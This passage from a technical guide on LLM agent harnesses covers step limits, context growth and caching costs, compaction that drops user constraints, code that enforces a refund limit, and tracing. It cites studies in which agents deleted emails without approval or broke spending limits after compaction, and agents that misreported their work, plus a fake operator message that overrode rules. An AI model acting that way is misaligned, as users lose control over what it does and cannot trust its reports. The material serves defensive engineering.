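At the longest time limit, few runs still timed out, except among the small Qwen models, but many tasks remained unsolved. Raising the limit further would mostly have added cost.

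Where to set a limit depends on what a few more steps cost and how often they help. Suppose a step costs 2 cents and passing a refund to the staff costs $5. Ten more steps cost 20 cents, so they are worth running if they have more than a 4 percent chance of completing the job. The shop can estimate that chance from earlier runs, but only if it sometimes lets runs go past the current limit, since it can't tell from a run stopped at step 20 what would have happened by step 30. The calculation also ignores any harm the agent might do in the extra steps, which could matter far more than 20 cents if the agent can change a billing database.

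A run that hits its limit may have done part of the job, so restarting it from the beginning could repeat a refund. The harness should check what the run has already done before restarting it. If the run hits its limit while a refund request is in progress, the harness can wait briefly for the reply or record the refund as unconfirmed.

The harness should also use its own record of the calls to write the note to the staff, because a summary by the model might falsely report the job as complete. If a run ended after the refund but before the email, a useful note would be "$49.00 refunded on `ch_102`, no email sent, step limit reached".

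## How context grows and what it costs

In a typical loop, raising the step limit from 10 to 50 allows five times as many steps but can result in about 19 times as much input, because the harness resends the whole history to the model at every step. The refund agent needs that history to identify which charge to refund.

A long context can cause three problems, and a remedy for one may not help with the others. It costs more to process, the model may use the information in it less well, and it can exceed the context window.

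### Adding up the input

Let S be the number of tokens in the starting context, which holds the instructions, the schemas and the request. Suppose that each step adds a tokens, counting both the model's reply and the tool results. The model then receives S tokens at step 1, S + a at step 2, and S + (k − 1)a at step k. Over n steps, the starting context contributes nS, and the history contributes a × (0 + 1 + … + (n − 1)), so

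total input = nS + a · n(n − 1)/2

The table uses S = 5,000 and a = 2,000.

| Steps | From the starting context | From the history | Total input | Context at the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50,000 | 90,000 | 140,000 | 23,000 |
| 50 | 250,000 | 2,450,000 | 2,700,000 | 103,000 |
| 100 | 500,000 | 9,900,000 | 10,400,000 | 203,000 |

Total input grows quadratically with the number of steps, so doubling the steps in a long run almost quadruples the input. The formula holds only if the harness never shortens the history.

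In real runs, steps differ in size, and a large step adds more to the total input the earlier it comes. In a run of n steps, the harness resends anything added at step k n − k times. Over 50 steps, 2,000 tokens added at the first step account for 98,000 tokens of resent input, compared with 2,000 if they are added at step 49.

### What caching changes

A model computes intermediate values for each token in a text, and these depend only on that token and the ones before it. A service can therefore store the values and reuse them when a later request begins with the same text. This is called caching, and it suits agents because each request usually repeats the previous one and adds a little at the end.

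CometAPI's *GPT-6 Astra の概要* lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million tokens of ordinary input, $12.50 per million written to the cache, and $1 per million read from it. Without caching, the 2.7 million input tokens of the 50-step run would cost $27. With caching, the service writes each of the 103,000 different tokens once, for $1.29, and reads the other 2.6 million from the cache for $2.60. The total is about $3.90, plus the cost of the model's replies.

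Savings in practice are usually smaller. Lumer and colleagues found that caching cut the cost of agent workloads by 41 to 80 percent and the delay by 13 to 31 percent (cited in El-Ramly, 2026, *ACEM*).

Caching makes repeated tokens cheaper but doesn't reduce their number. In the example, doubling the run to 100 steps would raise the cost of cache reads from $2.60 to $10.20. Cached text also takes up just as much of the context window, and caching doesn't help the model use it better.

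The cache is also easy to invalidate. Current services reuse it only up to the first change in the text (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026, *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*). If a harness put the current time at the top of the instructions, the service would have to process everything after it again at each step.

Removing old text can therefore be expensive. Suppose the harness deletes a 30,000-token result from near the start of a 100,000-token context. At the prices above, the next step costs about 78 cents more, because the service has to process the remaining 70,000 tokens again. Each later step costs 3 cents less, so the deletion takes another 26 steps to pay for itself. Devoto and colleagues built a prototype that also reuses the cached values for unchanged text that follows an edit. It reduced input computation by 4 to 15 percent per request, with no measurable effect on accuracy,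 but they tested it with only one model.

### What coding agents spend

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured token use by eight models on 500 real programming problems, with four runs of each problem. The models, which ranged from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, are all older than the best models of late 2026. On average, the agents used more than a thousand times as many tokens as a chat about code. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, cache reads were the largest cost in every phase of the work, even at their reduced price.

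When each step adds a similar amount to the context, total input tokens grow quadratically. The researchers attribute the high totals to "exponential growth of input tokens", but they use "exponential" loosely. Exponential growth would multiply the total by a fixed factor at each step, which is much faster than quadratic growth.

Token use differed by up to 30 times between runs of the same problem, though on average the most expensive of four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest. If the history makes up most of the input and the steps are similar, about 40 percent more steps is enough to double the tokens a run uses.

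Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then leveled off. The expensive runs repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. Runs that are already going badly often last longer, so these results don't show that spending more makes an agent fail.

Some models used many more tokens on problems they failed to solve. Bai and colleagues compared 100 problems that no model solved with 230 that every model solved. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used fewer than half a million extra tokens on the unsolved problems, while Kimi-K2 used about 2 million extra. The researchers suggest that models have no reliable way to recognize a task they can't solve, so they keep exploring and rereading.

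### Predicting the cost of a run

It is hard to predict which runs will use the most tokens. Experts had estimated how long each of the 500 problems would take a programmer, but 6.7 percent of the problems rated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

The agents weren't good at predicting their own token use either. Bai and colleagues let them inspect each problem and estimate the tokens they would need. The correlation between estimated and actual use was at most 0.39, where 1 would be perfect, and every model tended to guess too low. For Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, the estimate alone cost more than twice as much as the task.

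Token use is easier to predict once a run is under way, because each later call resends the tokens already in the context. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) uses this in a forecasting program. If the first part of a run adds g tokens to the context and the rest of the run makes m more calls, those calls will resend g × m tokens. The program can measure g but has to predict m. In the earlier example, the first 10 steps add 20,000 tokens. If the run continues for another 40 steps, resending those tokens will take 800,000 input tokens, whatever else the agent does.

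Across six models and four sets of tasks, TokenCast's forecasts before a run began had an average error about 2 percent larger than the best alternative's. When it updated its forecast after completed calls, its error was 28 percent smaller than the best alternative's. The researchers also replayed recorded runs with a budget based on the forecast, which used 21 percent fewer tokens than a fixed budget while letting the same share of runs finish. A forecast can be wrong, so a harness that uses one also needs a fixed limit.

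### Using information in a long context

A long context can also make the model's answers worse, even when the window has plenty of room left. *CORVUS* (2026) lists several early findings. Nelson Liu and colleagues showed in 2023 that models often missed information in the middle of a long prompt. Du and colleagues later found that longer inputs could reduce accuracy even when the model retrieved the right information. Chroma's *Context Rot* tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks.

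Models from 2026 are much better at finding a fact in a long text, but they still have trouble using the text in other ways. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. The strongest models scored almost perfectly at recall, which means finding a fact stated in the input. They did worse at state tracking, which means working out the result of many small changes, such as what a file contains after a series of edits. In the state-tracking scores below, 0 is the average over all models and lengths, and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

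| Model | 8,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.07 | 1.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.04 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.04 | 0.52 |

Length alone may not explain the drop, because the longer inputs also contained more changes to track. The researchers also told the models not to use code. In practice, an agent can often avoid the problem by reopening the file instead of reconstructing its contents from the history.

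Results on GraphWalks, which fills the context with a network of links, show a similar difference between tasks. Agentpedia quotes scores from the system card for Anthropic's Mythos 5. When Mythos 5 had to follow links outward from a starting point, its F1 score fell from 91.1 at about 256,000 tokens to 79.4 at a million, while Opus 4.8's fell from 85.9 to 68.1. But Mythos 5 still scored 97.5 at a million tokens when it only had to find the points that link directly to a given one.

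Following a chain can be hard even when the context contains every link. In *GraphNIAH*, Tran and Saparov (2026) asked models whether a series of citations connected two scientific papers. On chains of 16 or 32 papers, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models did no better than guessing, mostly because they answered "no".

A long history may also lead the model to give up. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied four open models searching for answers to difficult questions. On one set of web questions, 58 percent of GLM-4.7's runs ended with the model giving up or offering a wrong answer it was unsure of, usually long before the context window was full. This happened even on questions that the same model answered correctly in most other runs. It was more common in longer runs and, among runs of similar length, in those with more failed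 searches. Telling the model to continue lowered the rate only from 58.2 to 57.8 percent.

Not all the evidence points to length as the cause. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) gave nine models the same series of operations with either the full history or a shortened one. Success fell as the number of operations grew, and it fell faster with the shortened history. The models were old or small, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so the result may not hold for current ones. In *LongSocialBench* (2026), 18 models answered questions about online discussions, and their accuracy was only weakly related to the length of the discussion.

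A larger window can be worth having despite these losses, because a model can't use a fact that is no longer in its context. *EdgeBench* (2026) compared two versions of Opus 4.8 on 42 long tasks, one with a 200,000-token window and one with a million-token window. The version with the larger window scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve, although both could keep notes in files.

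### When one result fills the context

With the numbers used earlier, a run would fill a window of 200,000 tokens after 97 steps, and GPT-6 Astra's window of about 1.05 million tokens after 522. The harness then has to remove or summarize some of the context before the run can continue.

A single tool result can make a run reach that point much sooner. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reports that one long series of software tests can add 30,000 tokens, as much as 15 ordinary steps in the example. If those tokens arrive at step 10 of a 50-step run, the harness resends them 40 times, which adds 1.2 million tokens, or 44 percent, to the run's input. *LCM* (2026) notes that one large log file or dataset can fill the entire window in a single turn.

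Suppose `list_charges` returns 3,000 charges for a business customer, with a duplicate pair somewhere in the middle. The harness can truncate a result this long, return it in pages, or store it in a file and give the model only part of it.

| Method | What the model receives | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | The beginning of the list, or the beginning and the end | The duplicate pair, and possibly the fact that the list is incomplete |
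| Paging | One page for each call | Pages it never requests, or a pair split between two pages |
| File | A short excerpt or description and the file's location | Anything that its searches don't match |

Truncation without a notice is the most dangerous of these because the harness itself removes data and the model gets no sign that anything is missing, as with the half table of sales that led an agent to report the wrong total. With a line such as "showing 100 of 3,000 charges", the model could at least see that there is more to read.

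Paging works well when the answer is likely to be on the first page. If the agent needs the whole list, paging doesn't save space. A 30,000-token result split into ten pages still puts 30,000 tokens into the context, and it takes nine more steps, each of which resends the history. An agent may also stop before the last page. Ajenifujah and colleagues didn't test paging, but in some of the failures they traced, the agent answered without looking up the item that decided the answer.

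Storing the result in a file keeps all of it available. In *Knowledge Graphs as Files* (2026), the harness saves the complete output of every command. If the output is too long, the model receives only the beginning and the end, with a notice giving the full size and the file's location. The terminal agent moved any output of more than 8,000 characters to a file. Together with short summaries of smaller outputs, this let a typical session run for 30 to 40 turns before the context overflowed, instead of 15 to 20.

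The description that replaces the file determines what the model knows about it. LCM's software lists the columns of a table or the functions in a program, and has a language model summarize ordinary text. The agent in *Solving Context Window Overflow in AI Agents* (2025) receives only a short identifier, which it can pass to another tool that loads the data. This lets the agent work with data far larger than its context window, but if the first tool returned the wrong data, the agent might never see any sign of the mistake.

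If the 3,000 charges were in a file, the refund agent could run a short program that compares every charge with the others, as the fixed pipeline does. A text search would be riskier because the file might record amounts in cents. A search for "49.00" would then find nothing, and the agent could conclude that the customer was never charged. The program should also report how many charges it compared, so that the agent can tell an empty result based on 3,000 charges from one based on none.

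## What is lost when the history is shortened

Even a harness that moves long tool results to files will fill the context window if the run lasts long enough. It then has to compact the context, which is what line 9 of the ten-line loop does. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, describe how several coding agents do this. A typical compaction goes as follows:

1. The harness compares the number of tokens in the context with a threshold, often 90 to 95 percent of the window.
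2. Once the context passes the threshold, the harness selects what to shorten. Codex selects the whole conversation, while some other harnesses keep the latest messages word for word.
3. The harness sends the selected text to the model with a fixed request for a summary.
4. It starts a fresh context containing the standing instructions, the schemas and the summary.
5. If it has saved the old history, it can also tell the model where to find it.

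The next compaction starts from this new context, so it summarizes the earlier summary again. Codex displays a warning that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

### How a $100 limit disappears

Suppose an employee of the shop asks the agent to refund every duplicate among a business customer's 3,000 charges, and adds "ask me before refunding over $100". After forty steps the context passes the threshold, and the model writes this summary:

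```
Task: refund duplicate charges for Hartley Catering.
Done: checked charges 1-1,840. Refunded 11 duplicates, $312.50 in all.
Next: check charges 1,841-3,000 and refund any duplicates.
```

At step 43 the agent finds a duplicate charge of $240 and refunds it without asking. The refund call is valid, and the summary describes the agent's progress accurately. But the summary omits the employee's $100 limit, and the fresh context doesn't include the message in which she set it. None of the first eleven refunds came near $100, so the limit had not affected the work the model was summarizing.

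### Ways to shorten a history

A summary by the working model is the usual method, but there are others.

| Method | What leaves the context | How the agent can get it back |
|---|---|---|
| Self-summary | Everything the summary omits | From its files, or by asking the user |
| Clearing old tool results | The results, but not the calls or the user's messages | By calling the tool again, if that is safe |
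| Self-summary with the history saved to a file | Everything the summary omits | By searching the file |
| Self-summary when the model chooses | Everything the summary omits | From its files, or by asking the user |

Clearing old tool results would have kept the $100 limit, because the employee's message would have stayed in place. It can also be cheaper, since no model has to write a summary. On a standard set of programming problems, an agent solved as many with clearing as with summarization, at lower cost. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) concludes from this and other results that rewriting the context, rather than shortening it, causes the loss of constraints. That seems too strong, because a harness that drops its oldest messages will drop any rule they contain. Clearing results also frees a limited amount of space, so a long run may still need a summary.

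Compacting at a fixed threshold can also interrupt a half-finished search or calculation. Letting the model choose when to compact addresses this problem. In *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the model a tool for compacting its own context and a short set of guidelines, which tell it to compact after finishing part of the task, but not in the middle of a derivation or when it is stuck. Without the guidelines, open models often used the tool at unhelpful moments or never used it. Better timing may protect unfinished work, but the summary can still omit the $100 limit.

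### Why no summary is safe for every later question

Chai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KVMEM*, give a short argument that no lossy method can keep everything an agent might need. Let C(H) be the shortened version of a history H. There are fewer short texts than long ones, so some different histories must share a shortened version:

C(H₁) = C(H₂), although H₁ ≠ H₂

Suppose the employee set the $100 limit in history H₁ but not in H₂, and both histories lead to the summary above. When the $240 duplicate turns up, the agent should ask in H₁ and make the refund in H₂, but the model receives the same text in both cases. If it asks with probability p, it is wrong with probability 1 − p in H₁ and p in H₂. These add up to 1, so in at least one of the two cases the agent is wrong at least half the time. A stronger model can't avoid this, because the summary doesn't show whether the employee set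 the limit.

The argument doesn't show how often such a question comes up. If the later questions are predictable, a short summary may be enough to answer all of them. Tirmazi and colleagues make this precise by treating compaction as a message between two people. Alice has the history and sends Bob one message of limited length. Bob then receives a question that Alice couldn't see and has to answer it from her message alone. They prove that, for a given set of questions and error rate, the smallest sufficient summary is exactly as long as the shortest message Bob would need. Known results about such messages therefore also give the minimum size of a summary.

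Real summaries can fall far short of that limit. In one test, the researchers had Anthropic's compaction service shorten a context containing 15,000 items, telling it that the only later questions would be whether a given item was on the list. The answers based on the summary were little better than guesses. A Bloom filter, a compact table of bits designed for this kind of question, made far fewer errors at the same size. Few agents need to remember 15,000 arbitrary items, but the result shows that a summary can lose information that would have fit in the same space.

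### Keeping the full history on disk

The harness can save everything, since storage is cheap and many agents already keep a full transcript. This answers the argument above in one sense, because the two histories differ on disk even though their summaries are the same.

However, the agent still has to open the file, and it decides whether to do so based on the summary. In the refund case, nothing in the context suggests that a limit ever existed, so the agent has no reason to search for one. It would find the limit if it searched the history before every refund, but someone would have to know in advance that refunds need this search.

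The harness could instead write a fresh summary from the full history for each question. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate the cost for a session of 800,000 tokens and a summary of 100,000, at Anthropic's prices for Claude Fable 5. Reading the history costs $8. Writing the summary costs $5 and takes about 26 minutes.

*Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) studies how agents use a saved history in practice. It uses a real session in which a coding agent had to stop stray line breaks from appearing when a user copied text with the mouse. The agent, running on Qwen3.8-27B, had worked out how to change the copy function and decided to do so, but the harness compacted its context before the agent had written any code. Afterwards the agent built a workaround and told the user that the copy function couldn't be changed.

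The researchers restarted the session many times from just before that compaction, using different methods. Without compaction, the agent kept to its decision in all 15 runs. With an ordinary summary, it did so in 13 of 35, and 26 of the 35 summaries flatly stated that the change was impossible. The researchers' own method keeps the user's messages and the agent's visible text word for word, and provides a tool for searching the rest. With that method, the agent kept to its decision in 24 of 35 runs.

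Agents used the search tool in 26 of the 35 runs, but mostly to recover exact outputs such as test results. Only 8 of their 37 searches were for the design or earlier decisions. Six of these returned the original plan, and the agents followed it in five of those six runs. When the researchers removed the text that explained what was missing and how to recover it, agents still searched in 16 runs, but never for the design. The test covered one session and one decision, so the rates won't carry over to other work. But the results suggest that agents search for details they know they lack and often don't look for a decision they have forgotten making.

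Chai and colleagues' software stores the values the model computed for the old text and, at each step, automatically brings back the parts that seem most relevant, so the agent doesn't have to ask for them. On long programming tasks, this raised the success rate from 43.8 to 48.4 percent. The method requires access to the inside of the model, which companies that sell a model as an online service don't usually give.

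### The October 2026 study

Most earlier tests of compaction used small models or artificial histories. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested larger models on tasks long enough to fill a context naturally. They ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in the same harness, OpenCode, on parts of three benchmarks:

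- PaperBench, where an agent reproduces a machine-learning paper by writing the code from scratch (three papers).
- ProgramBench, where it rebuilds a program that it can run but whose source code it can't see (two programs).
- PostTrainBench, where it has ten hours to train a small language model further (two models and three target tests).

They varied the threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, with two runs for each task and setting. At the lowest threshold, Opus 4.6 compacted about 5 times per run, GPT-5.4 about 15 times and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28 times. At the highest, all three averaged two or fewer. Gemini's results are not very informative because its context grew so slowly that it rarely compacted.

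The compaction threshold made no measurable difference to Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, which both have windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, did worse on PaperBench when it compacted early. It scored 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above. Its ProgramBench score barely changed, and its PostTrainBench results varied too much to support a conclusion. Newer models may write better summaries or have had more practice at continuing from them, but the results don't separate these explanations.

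The researchers also compared five compaction methods at the lowest threshold. None beat the ordinary self-summary. On PaperBench:

- Clearing old tool results, combined with a summary when needed, scored about the same.
- Saving the full history to a file made little difference to the two models with large windows, and lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score from 0.38 to about 0.24.
- Removing the model's earlier reasoning before the summary lowered GPT-5.4's score from 0.59 to 0.43, but didn't hurt the other two.
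- Having the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summary lowered GPT-5.4's score to 0.43 and GPT-5.3-Codex's to 0.18, while Opus 4.6 stayed within the margin of error.

A team that tests a cheaper method on one model therefore can't assume that it will work on another.

### Rules disappear while scores hold up

To prevent cheating, ProgramBench forbids the agent from copying the original program or using the internet and requires it to write its own implementation. These rules appear only in the opening message, so after a compaction they remain in the context only if the summary includes them. The request for a summary explicitly called for constraints that should persist.

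The first summary in a run omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93, and the thirtieth omitted 2.65. Once one summary omits a rule, the next has nothing to copy it from. Part of the rise may also reflect which models were still compacting later in the runs. The GPT models compacted far more often than Opus 4.6 and omitted more rules, at 2.73 per summary for GPT-5.3-Codex and 1.76 for GPT-5.4, compared with 0.51 for Opus.

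Salle and colleagues then looked at 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents. A model extracted 269 constraints that users had set before a compaction, and judged whether the next summary kept each one. The summaries lost 19 percent of the constraints overall. They lost only 6.2 percent of the descriptions of what to build, but 35.9 percent of the instructions on how to work and 36.8 percent of the limits on what to touch. When a model from another family judged the summaries, the overall loss was higher, at 24.5 percent, but the contrast between categories was the same.

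The researchers argue that benchmarks hide this kind of loss because they are "compaction-friendly". The goal stays fixed, nobody adds instructions along the way, and the agent's progress is in its files. An agent that forgets what it has built can read its own code, but it can't learn from the code that the user told it not to use the internet. A score based on whether the program works won't show that the agent has lost this instruction.

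Some results fit this account. When the researchers gave runs that broke a rule a score of zero, scores fell as the number of compactions rose, while the ordinary scores stayed flat. But runs with more compactions are also longer, so the agent has more chances to cheat. In 10 of the 12 Opus runs that broke a rule on the two main programs, the agent broke it before the first compaction.

A more direct test was inconclusive. Among runs with no violations before the first compaction, agents broke 0.6 percent of the rules that the latest summary had dropped and 0.3 percent of those it had kept, counting each rule once per compaction. In the real sessions, the figures were 29 and 19 percent, excluding rules that never came up again. Both differences could be due to chance, so the study shows that rules disappear but not that losing them made agents break them.

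### When the missing rule matters

Other experiments do show this, by giving the agent an opportunity to break the rule soon after compaction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until the user said so. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The summary had dropped the instruction in 75 sessions, including 28 of the 30 with violations. When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, violations fell to 13 sessions.

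In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) found a similar pattern with seven models and nine rules, one of which forbade purchases above $100. No model broke a rule that was in its context. After compaction, models broke the rules in 30 percent of trials, and the rate for the $100 rule rose by 43 points. For five of the models, Chen had a model judge whether each summary had kept the rule. The violation rate was 0 percent when the rule had survived and 38 percent when it hadn't. Chen also wrote a summary by hand that left out the rule, and one model then broke the rule 60 percent of the time. Putting the rule back into the same summary reduced this to zero.

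Chen's compactor had a tight word limit, and each test ended with a request that invited a violation, so these rates don't apply to everyday use. They still explain how Salle and colleagues could find many lost rules but few consequences, since losing a $100 refund limit does no harm until a refund over $100 comes up.

The share of rules that survive also depends heavily on the setting. Wang and colleagues found that an average of only 17 percent of user constraints survived compaction, compared with the 81 percent in real coding sessions. Most of their summaries came from smaller open models with windows of around 128,000 tokens. They simulated a nearly full window by adding one of 15 handwritten constraints to 100,000 tokens of existing material, much of it stitched together from separate conversations. A constraint such as "don't act until I tell you to" may have looked like a stray remark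 in that material. The 81 percent also includes descriptions of what to build, which summaries keep well but Wang and colleagues didn't count as constraints. The artificial setting isn't the whole explanation, though, because when they tested 126 constraints that programmers had written in real requests, no method kept more than 28.6 percent.

A summary can also introduce rules or permissions that never existed. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) checked summaries by two small open models against a record of what the agent was allowed to do. Invented restrictions appeared in 1.2 percent of one model's summaries and 2.4 percent of the other's, and false approvals in 0.1 and 1.3 percent. Some of the false approvals extended permission to delete one record to other records. When Chu replaced the false approvals with neutral text, unauthorized actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120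 runs. The drop was smaller in a later set of 48 runs, from 17 to 11. The refund agent could make the same mistake if the employee approved one $150 refund and the summary recorded that she had approved large refunds.

### Keeping the limit in force

The simplest protection is to keep the rule out of the text that the harness compacts. In this method, which Chen calls pinning, the harness stores the rule separately and adds it word for word to the context after every compaction. Pinning took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero for all seven models. In a separate test, the agents still completed 99 percent of the permitted actions. Putting the rule in the standing instructions works equally well if the harness always preserves them, but an employee who sets a limit partway through a conversation usually can't edit those instructions.

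A person or program has to recognize a rule before the harness can pin it. Wang and colleagues have a small model read each user message and copy any constraints to a list. The list captured 90 to 95 percent of constraints, and adding it to the compacted context raised compliance from about 54 percent to 93 to 96 percent. The harness also has to update the list when a user withdraws a rule. A pinned rule is still only text, and the model may disregard it. In Chen's trials, a fake operator message canceling the pinned rules led to violations 17 percent of the time, and 10 percent after he strengthened the wording.

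Checking the summary can catch a wider range of losses, including facts about the work itself. Ordinary checks look for statements that the source doesn't support, so they easily miss omissions. In *Slipstream*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) found that omissions caused about 90 percent of the failures in their tests. Their software lets the agent continue with the full context while another process writes the summary. A model then checks whether the summary contains what the agent relied on in the few steps it took during that time, and repairs the summary if not. This raised accuracy by up to 8.8 percentage points. It also cut running time by up to 39.7 percent, because the agent no longer had to wait for the summary.

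The check covers only two to four steps on average. That is often enough for facts the agent is currently using, since most of the errors the researchers observed showed up within three steps. But if the agent makes only small refunds during those steps, nothing will reveal that the $100 limit is missing.

For a rule about money, the surest remedy is to enforce it in the harness, with amounts in cents:

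```
1   if call.name == "refund_charge":
2       total = already_refunded(charge_id) + amount
3       if total > 10000 and not approved(charge_id, total):
4           return "Refunds over $100 need approval. Ask the user."
5   return run(call)
```

Line 4 blocks the $240 refund whatever the summary omits. Line 2 adds up earlier refunds of the same charge, so the agent can't get around the limit with three refunds of $80. The function `approved` should read a record that only the employee can change, for example by pressing a button, so that a false approval in a summary has no effect. Jarmak (2026) notes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a warning in a prompt doesn't limit what the agent can do.

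The code must also get its limit from the employee's original instruction or the shop's settings. Some security software uses a model to work out which actions the user's request permits. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) tested such software when it read the summary instead of the request. When a small model wrote the summaries, attacks that the software had blocked before compaction succeeded afterwards about as often as with no protection.

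Many instructions are too vague to enforce in code. Code can compare an amount with $100, but it can't easily apply "ask me if anything looks odd", so the harness would have to pin that instruction and rely on the model to follow it.

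## Monitoring runs whose path is not known in advance

Engineers usually monitor a fixed pipeline by tracking how many requests each stage handles, how long they take and how many return an error code. This works because every run goes through the same stages. If the payment system goes down, the error rate at line 4 of the refund pipeline rises, and an engineer knows which stage to check.

An agent's run can go wrong without changing any of these numbers. Suppose a customer writes that the shop charged her twice for one order. The payment system lists four charges, newest first. The first two, at $29.00 each and a minute apart, are for gift cards she bought for two friends. The other two, at $49.00 each, are the duplicates. To save space, the harness passes only the first two entries to the model. The model mistakes the gift card charges for the duplicates, refunds one of them and emails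 the customer.

| Signal (invented figures) | This run | Normal refund runs |
|---|---|---|
| Status codes | Three successful calls | Three successful calls |
| Time | 11 seconds | 8 to 15 seconds |
| Model replies | 4 | 4 |
| Ending | Reply without a tool call | Reply without a tool call |

The customer is still missing $49 and has a $29 refund she didn't ask for. A pipeline could make the same mistake, since `find_duplicate` might match the gift cards too, but an engineer could reproduce the error by running line 2 on the same charges. The agent's choice depended on the text it received at that step of that run.

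Counting completed runs doesn't help either. Jarmak reports that in a test of four models on 50 tasks, one model submitted work in every trial but solved the task in only 44 percent of them.

### What a trace has to contain

To explain the wrong refund, an engineer needs the model's exact context at the second step. The model's choice looks absurd beside the payment system's log, which has all four charges, but reasonable given the context, which had only two. The log and the context also differ whenever the harness truncates a result, compacts the history or retries a call without noting it in the context.

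| What the trace records | What an engineer can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The exact context at each step | The model never received the $49 charges |
| Versions of the model, instructions, schemas and harness | Whether the problem began with a recent change |
| The model's raw reply and the call the harness read from it | Whether the model or the parser got the charge ID wrong |
| Each tool result, before and after the harness changed it | The harness dropped two charges |
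| Retries, compactions and blocked calls | Whether the harness did something the model didn't ask for |
| Time, tokens and cost of each step | Which step made a run slow or expensive |
| The reason the run ended | Whether the model stopped or a limit stopped it |

The last row needs a separate field for why the run ended, because the final reply may not show it. Jarmak also describes traces that log one event when a request is sent and another when its result is saved. If the harness crashes between the two, the trace contains a request with no saved result, which marks where a refund may or may not have gone through.

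An engineer who has the exact context can also resend it to the model a few dozen times to see how often the model picks the gift cards.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for records like these, so that different monitoring tools can read them. In its format, a trace is made up of spans, each recording one timed operation. Under its conventions for generative AI, the refund run would produce one span for the agent, four for the model's replies and three for the tool calls.

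OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* separates fields that software normally records from fields it records only if a developer opts in.

| Normally recorded | Opt-in only |
|---|---|
| Model requested and model that replied | Instructions |
| Tokens used, including cached tokens | Messages sent to the model and its replies |
| Why the model stopped generating | Descriptions of the available tools |
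| Type of error, if any | Arguments of each tool call |
| Name of the tool and ID of the call | Result of each tool call |

By default, the trace of the wrong refund would therefore show that `refund_charge` ran without an error, but not which charge it refunded. The trace would also leave out the context.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds fields for the agent's name, version and conversation. Its finish-reason field covers only the model's replies. A team that wants to count runs cut off by the step limit should therefore add a field for why the run ended.

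The conventions are not final. They have moved to their own repository, according to the notice at OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions*, and the software company TrueFoundry advises developers to track versions because the field names may still change. Companies are adopting them anyway. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic began a public test of a feature that exports traces of Claude agents in OpenTelemetry's format. Connecting an agent framework to the conventions still takes a lot of engineering time. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a trial in which agents do much of this work and engineers review it.

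### What it costs to keep the text

OpenTelemetry makes the text optional because it is large and often sensitive. In the 50-step run from the section on context growth, the model received 2.7 million tokens in total. At about 4 bytes per token, saving the full context at every step would take 10.8 megabytes. A thousand such runs a day would fill almost 4 terabytes a year.

Most of that is repetition. If the harness saves each message once and records only a list of message IDs for each step, the same run takes about 0.4 megabytes, and an engineer can still rebuild every context exactly. The harness must save a new version whenever it changes a message, or the rebuilt context will be wrong. The conventions allow truncating long messages in the trace, but this is riskier because the removed text may be what explains the run.

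Protecting privacy is harder. The refund trace contains the customer's name, her purchases and whatever else she wrote. For production systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately, with its own access controls, and putting only a reference to it in the span. A shop may also want to delete the text after a while. But if it does so after 30 days and the customer complains on day 40, nobody can find out why the agent refunded a gift card.

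### Eight weeks with one assistant

Failures that nobody notices don't appear in statistics, so it is hard to say how many ordinary monitoring misses. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) provides a detailed record from one system, a personal assistant that Wu built and operates. The assistant runs about 40 scheduled jobs, uses models from eight providers and sends its replies and daily digests through chat apps. By June 2026 it had 4,286 unit tests, which check small pieces of code, and 827 further checks on its configuration and behavior.

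Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed while every automated indicator looked normal. The failures went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days. People noticed about 70 percent of them because the assistant's output looked wrong to them, for example when a digest seemed shallow or hadn't arrived.

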